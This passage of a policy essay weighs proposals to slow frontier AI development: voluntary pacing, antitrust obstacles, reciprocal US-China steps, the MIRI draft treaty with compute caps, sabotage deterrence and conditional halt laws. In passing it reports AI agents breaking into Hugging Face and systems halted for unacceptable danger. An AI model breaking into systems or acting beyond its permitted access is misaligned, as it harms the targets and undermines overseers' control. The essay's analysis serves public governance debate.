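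Amodei would also protect the lead over China directly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. These measures make the plan safer if China refuses to cooperate, but they also give China less reason to agree. Beijing called the proposed slowdown part of a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who say both sides of the American debate want to contain China. The article appeared in a state newspaper that has an obvious interest in promoting that view, but Amodei does say he wants to keep China behind.

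The voluntary part of the plan has no penalty for a company that breaks its word. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warn that if one major developer defects, almost as much risk remains. They add that the industry hasn't yet agreed whether a "paced" company would limit capabilities, compute or the share of resources spent on new systems.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference, who did much to keep DNA research from outpacing their understanding of its risks, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. AI developers are in a position much closer to Boeing's.

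### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American competition law could make a voluntary slowdown illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could easily qualify. A safety motive may not protect it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, which the society defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that a group can't defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, and left any exception for safety to Congress.

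Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. One option is a waiver from competition law. According to The Times of Israel, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in a response to Amodei's essay that a small group of companies from one country would be writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption from competition law before it acts on safety. That is correct for steps a company takes alone, such as admitting evaluators or delaying its own model, but it leaves open whether several companies may legally agree on a common pace. Leicht and Singer report the argument that the president could use competition law to stop such an agreement, so a hostile administration might block a slowdown that every company wanted.

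Shared safety standards are easier to defend in court than shared delays. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* cites a jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. With a common scale, each company still decides for itself when to release a model. If the same companies agreed to hold every new model for 60 days, they would be restricting what customers could buy.

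A law that makes every developer wait the same length of time largely avoids the problem, because the companies would be obeying Congress rather than agreeing with each other. It would also partly answer Gomez, since elected officials would set the pace, although Canada, where Cohere is based, would have no vote.

### "We stop when you stop"

A state can make its halt conditional on its rival's behaviour. Kennedy did this when he pledged not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't, and the matched nuclear withdrawals of 1991 were similar. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood described a general method in which one side announces a small step, carries it out and invites the other to match it. If the other side does, the next step is bigger.

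The United States might postpone one large training run for 30 days and let China confirm that the chips were off. China would then switch off a comparable cluster. If both steps went well, the two countries could extend the arrangement to more clusters or a longer period.

Small steps help because each side can respond to what the other just did. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state that continues while its rival pauses gains 5.6, and both lose 20 if both continue. If they choose only once, each has a reason to cheat. If they choose every month, with the same payoffs scaled down, each can pause only as long as it believes the other is pausing. A state that cheats then gains 5.6 of the smaller units a month until its rival responds, after which both lose 20 a month.

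Let *δ* be the chance each month that the contest continues into another month, and let *m* be the number of months before cheating meets a response. Cheating doesn't pay if

*δ*^*m* ≥ 5.6/25.6

| Months before a response | Monthly chance of continuing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 6 | 78% |
| 12 | 88% |

The payoffs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Slow detection makes a conditional promise much weaker, and so does the belief that a decisive breakthrough is close. A state that expects to win outright next month has little to fear from its rival's response the month after. A government that wants reciprocal steps should therefore try them while both sides still expect the contest to last.

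Steps can also build trust when each side would prefer to stop but doubts that the other will. In the earlier stag hunt, a state needed to be 64% confident that its rival would pause before it would pause too. Suppose Washington starts out 50% confident, and thinks that a China determined to race would still honour a one-month step half the time, to appear cooperative. One honoured step raises Washington's confidence to 67%, and a second raises it to 80%.

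Opponents expect the rival not to reciprocate the first step, just as Reagan did not when Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing. The best protection is to keep the first step short. If China ignores a 30-day pause, the United States loses at most about a month of its lead and learns something about China's intentions. Lifland proposes a riskier version, in which the United States pauses AI research and development before negotiating. That would better show that the United States is serious, but without a deadline it could lose its lead during the talks.

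A conditional offer also works only if the government making it would welcome a matching response. In his November essay, Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. If everyone stopped, only the first reason would no longer apply. Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Governments should answer the same question before they make an offer, because a rival that accepts and is then turned down will be harder to persuade next time.

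### A treaty that caps training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed treaty text for a long multilateral pause. Scher and colleagues work at MIRI and think superintelligence built with anything like current methods could well kill everyone. Their treaty would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

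The draft sets limits by the size of a training run:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| below 10²² FLOP | no approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | approval and monitoring |
| above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |

These limits are strict. Epoch estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times as much compute as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

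The draft also bans groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their usual speed, they would take 18 days to reach the monitored threshold and about five years to reach the banned one. The limit has to be low because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 290 H100s for 100 days. That is far too few for a satellite to pick out, so governments would have to find the chips that already exist and bring the larger groups under inspection.

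A cheat might link 18 clusters of the permitted size over the internet, which together would have enough chips for that 100-day run, though slow connections would lengthen it. The treaty therefore also needs inspectors, informers and checks on what people do with their chips.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by two thirds a year. At that rate, a developer could train a model like Kimi K2.5 within the ban's compute limit after about 19 months, and one like GPT-5 after less than four years. The transformer design behind current language models alone brought roughly two years' worth of this progress. A compute limit without restrictions on research would therefore weaken every year, possibly in sudden jumps.

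The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, and each could verify compliance independently. A small council can change the rules quickly, but it would give other countries less say, which Kumari raises as a general worry about AI governance by two powers. The draft offers other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join, and denies AI chips to those that stay out.

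A violator would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions" to disrupt the work, with a dispute process meant to prevent unnecessary action. These threats are more credible against a small country than against one of the treaty's two founders, because sanctions on China would also hurt the United States, and an attack on a Chinese data centre could start a war.

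The draft sets no end date for its limits. Conditions for lifting them might include a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement that its methods would work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Any AI project that followed would be under global monitoring.

Scher and colleagues concede several worries held by critics of the race argument. They admit that the treaty would give up the American lead, cost the industry money and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, since governments would track researchers as well as chips. They argue that the present course is worse because it could put control of superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This is convincing only if superintelligence is fairly close and hard to control. For someone who doubts either, decades of restrictions on research are a very large sacrifice.

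They also admit that governments don't yet have the political will, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A milder treaty might be easier to reach. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a report that recommends a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would keep developing AI but take perhaps a decade to make progress that might otherwise take a year.

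### Threatening to sabotage the rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang suggest that states could restrain each other without an agreement, through what they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres. Because each state would expect this response, none would make the attempt.

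The design is attractive because it doesn't require states to trust each other or sign an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they recommend that states build data centres away from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

A threat to attack a rival's AI programme works only if a state can see what its rival is doing and stop it in time. Rendall and colleagues doubt that an attack would necessarily destroy the programme. Someone could copy the weights to another site before the first attack, and a state that kept its project secret might finish before anyone acted. The threshold for attacking is also vague. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which is easy to recognise, a "bid for dominance" in AI could look much like the normal growth of a large company.

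Another danger is a break-in like the one AI agents carried out at Hugging Face. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese data centre, Beijing could mistake the accident for sabotage and retaliate before anyone used the new incident channel to explain.

The threat of sabotage also does little to halt a state's own dangerous model. OpenAI's agents were not part of a bid for world dominance, so no rival would have had reason to stop them. A state that relied on deterrence would still need halt orders at home.

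A threat might lead to an agreement, though. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a hypothetical scenario in which an American system can do nearly all remote work and China threatens war if development continues. To avoid war, the United States accepts a slowdown that China verifies. Most of the monitoring takes place in the United States, because it has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China might also get the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains. In such a case, China could be the one demanding that the leader stop, the reverse of what Americans usually discuss.

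### Building the tools first

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking Washington to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The letter doesn't ask anyone to stop. Leicht and Singer counted nearly 1,400 signatures in mid-September. They consider the tools essential because companies and governments don't trust each other, but warn that researchers don't yet know what is technically possible or most useful.

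Building verification tools is the easiest proposal to defend against the race argument. A country can pay for power meters, chip registers and trials in data centres without slowing any of its models, and it doesn't fall behind if China refuses to join. Every other design in the table would work better with these tools, including deterrence, which depends on seeing what a rival is doing.

Preparation risks becoming a substitute for a decision. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because more chips will spread around the world in the meantime, and some may end up in secret sites. If developers train a dangerous model before the tools are ready, governments will have to control its use as well as further training, which is more invasive. The Washington Free Beacon claims it is already too late to stop cyberweapons, because Chinese hackers have used an open-weight model against Taiwanese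 government websites. That is a strong point about hacking with published models, but it doesn't apply to models that nobody has trained yet.

A government could reduce the risk of endless preparation by setting deadlines. For example, it could fund a year of trials in working data centres and commit in advance to making China an offer if the equipment passed.

### A national law with two triggers

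Neither Lieu's bill nor Sanders's depends on what another country does. The following law is an illustration that no one has proposed in this form. It treats halting a single dangerous model differently from a wider slowdown, because the race argument is much weaker against such a halt.

| | Order against one model | Wider slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | an auditor finds an unacceptable danger | agreed checks show that the rival has begun a matching slowdown |
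| What stops | release, internal use and further training of that model | part of frontier training at every domestic developer |
| Who decides | a safety agency, with appeal to a court | the president, reporting the evidence to Congress |
| Length | until the auditor confirms the repair | 30 days at a time, with a new check before each renewal |
| If the rival continues | the order stands | the slowdown lapses |

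The auditor's finding stops the model at once, regardless of what China is doing, while domestic competitors keep working. If auditors found the same fault in every leading model, the law should limit how long the resulting national pause may last without a matching step abroad. Six weeks would be a cautious limit for a country with a seven-month lead.

The wider slowdown can be partial instead of a full stop. Suppose both countries promise to work at half speed, but China secretly continues at its normal pace. Inspectors find out after four months, and the two governments argue about the evidence for another month. The United States has then lost two and a half months of a seven-month lead. If it had stopped completely, it would have lost five. Half speed gains less time for safety work, but misjudging the rival does much less damage.

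In 1992, Congress passed a law banning American nuclear tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which met the condition, but the United States didn't resume testing. A law that lifts a halt when a rival acts can therefore permit a country to restart without forcing it to.

Under the clause, a false alarm could end the slowdown, and a president who wanted to race would have a reason to find violations. The law could give China a short period to explain itself, during which the suspected cluster stays off. It could also require evidence that a committee of Congress can examine in secret. Chinese officials would worry that the United States might end the slowdown whenever it suited Washington. They could protect themselves with the same 30-day limit.

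If China broke the agreement and the halt lapsed, American companies could resume their other training runs, but a model that had failed its test should stay off until its developer fixed it. Otherwise, a violation in China would become an excuse to run a model that American auditors had found unsafe.

### How governments and analysts responded

The Trump administration has accepted parts of these ideas that don't slow anyone down. The White House accord of September recommends outside auditors, and the agreement with China includes an incident channel, which Amodei applauded. But Trump rejects a slowdown, and Treasury Secretary Bessent wants to hold developers accountable for what they build while staying ahead of China. In the same week that the heads of three AI companies called for a slower pace, House Speaker Johnson said, as Qi reports from Reuters, that the companies can regulate themselves.

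Outside analysts were cautious about a deal between the two governments but did not rule it out. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose title continues "Don’t count them out either", appeared on 14 September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The visit produced a dialogue but no slowdown. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's refusal probably reflects its current relations with the United States and could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If they are right, showing Chinese researchers how to find those signs might do more to bring about a mutual halt than publishing more essays in the United States.

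Others were more doubtful. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that the cooperation a slowdown needs is "highly unrealistic" at present. She suggested that governments make companies more responsible for the harm their models cause, or limit the companies' access to electricity and water. John Strand, who owns a computer security firm, told TechRadar that he didn't see how meaningful restrictions could work unless the leading states and developers moved in the same direction.

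The Washington Free Beacon argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools when cyberattacks are already common. This is a good reason to keep defensive tools running during a halt, which most of the designs allow. MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use, and an order against one faulty model leaves the others available. The objection is stronger if the halt lasts for years and attackers keep improving.

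Some supporters of a ban think conditional designs are too weak. Representative Casar still wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", Common Dreams reports. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have a bill that would stop the United States from building more AI computing power and from making related exports. The export limits might slow rivals that depend on American chips, but the domestic ban would apply regardless of what those rivals did.

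Any law that Trump opposes would need a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress. Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the November elections. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. He thinks whistleblower protection and incident reporting, as well as export controls, could attract that much support, but he doesn't yet see a two-thirds majority for slowing development. Congress could also put money for the government's AI testing centre into a bill that the president can't easily veto. Wiblin guesses that anything stronger will take another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face, and he wants people to draft the legislation before it happens.
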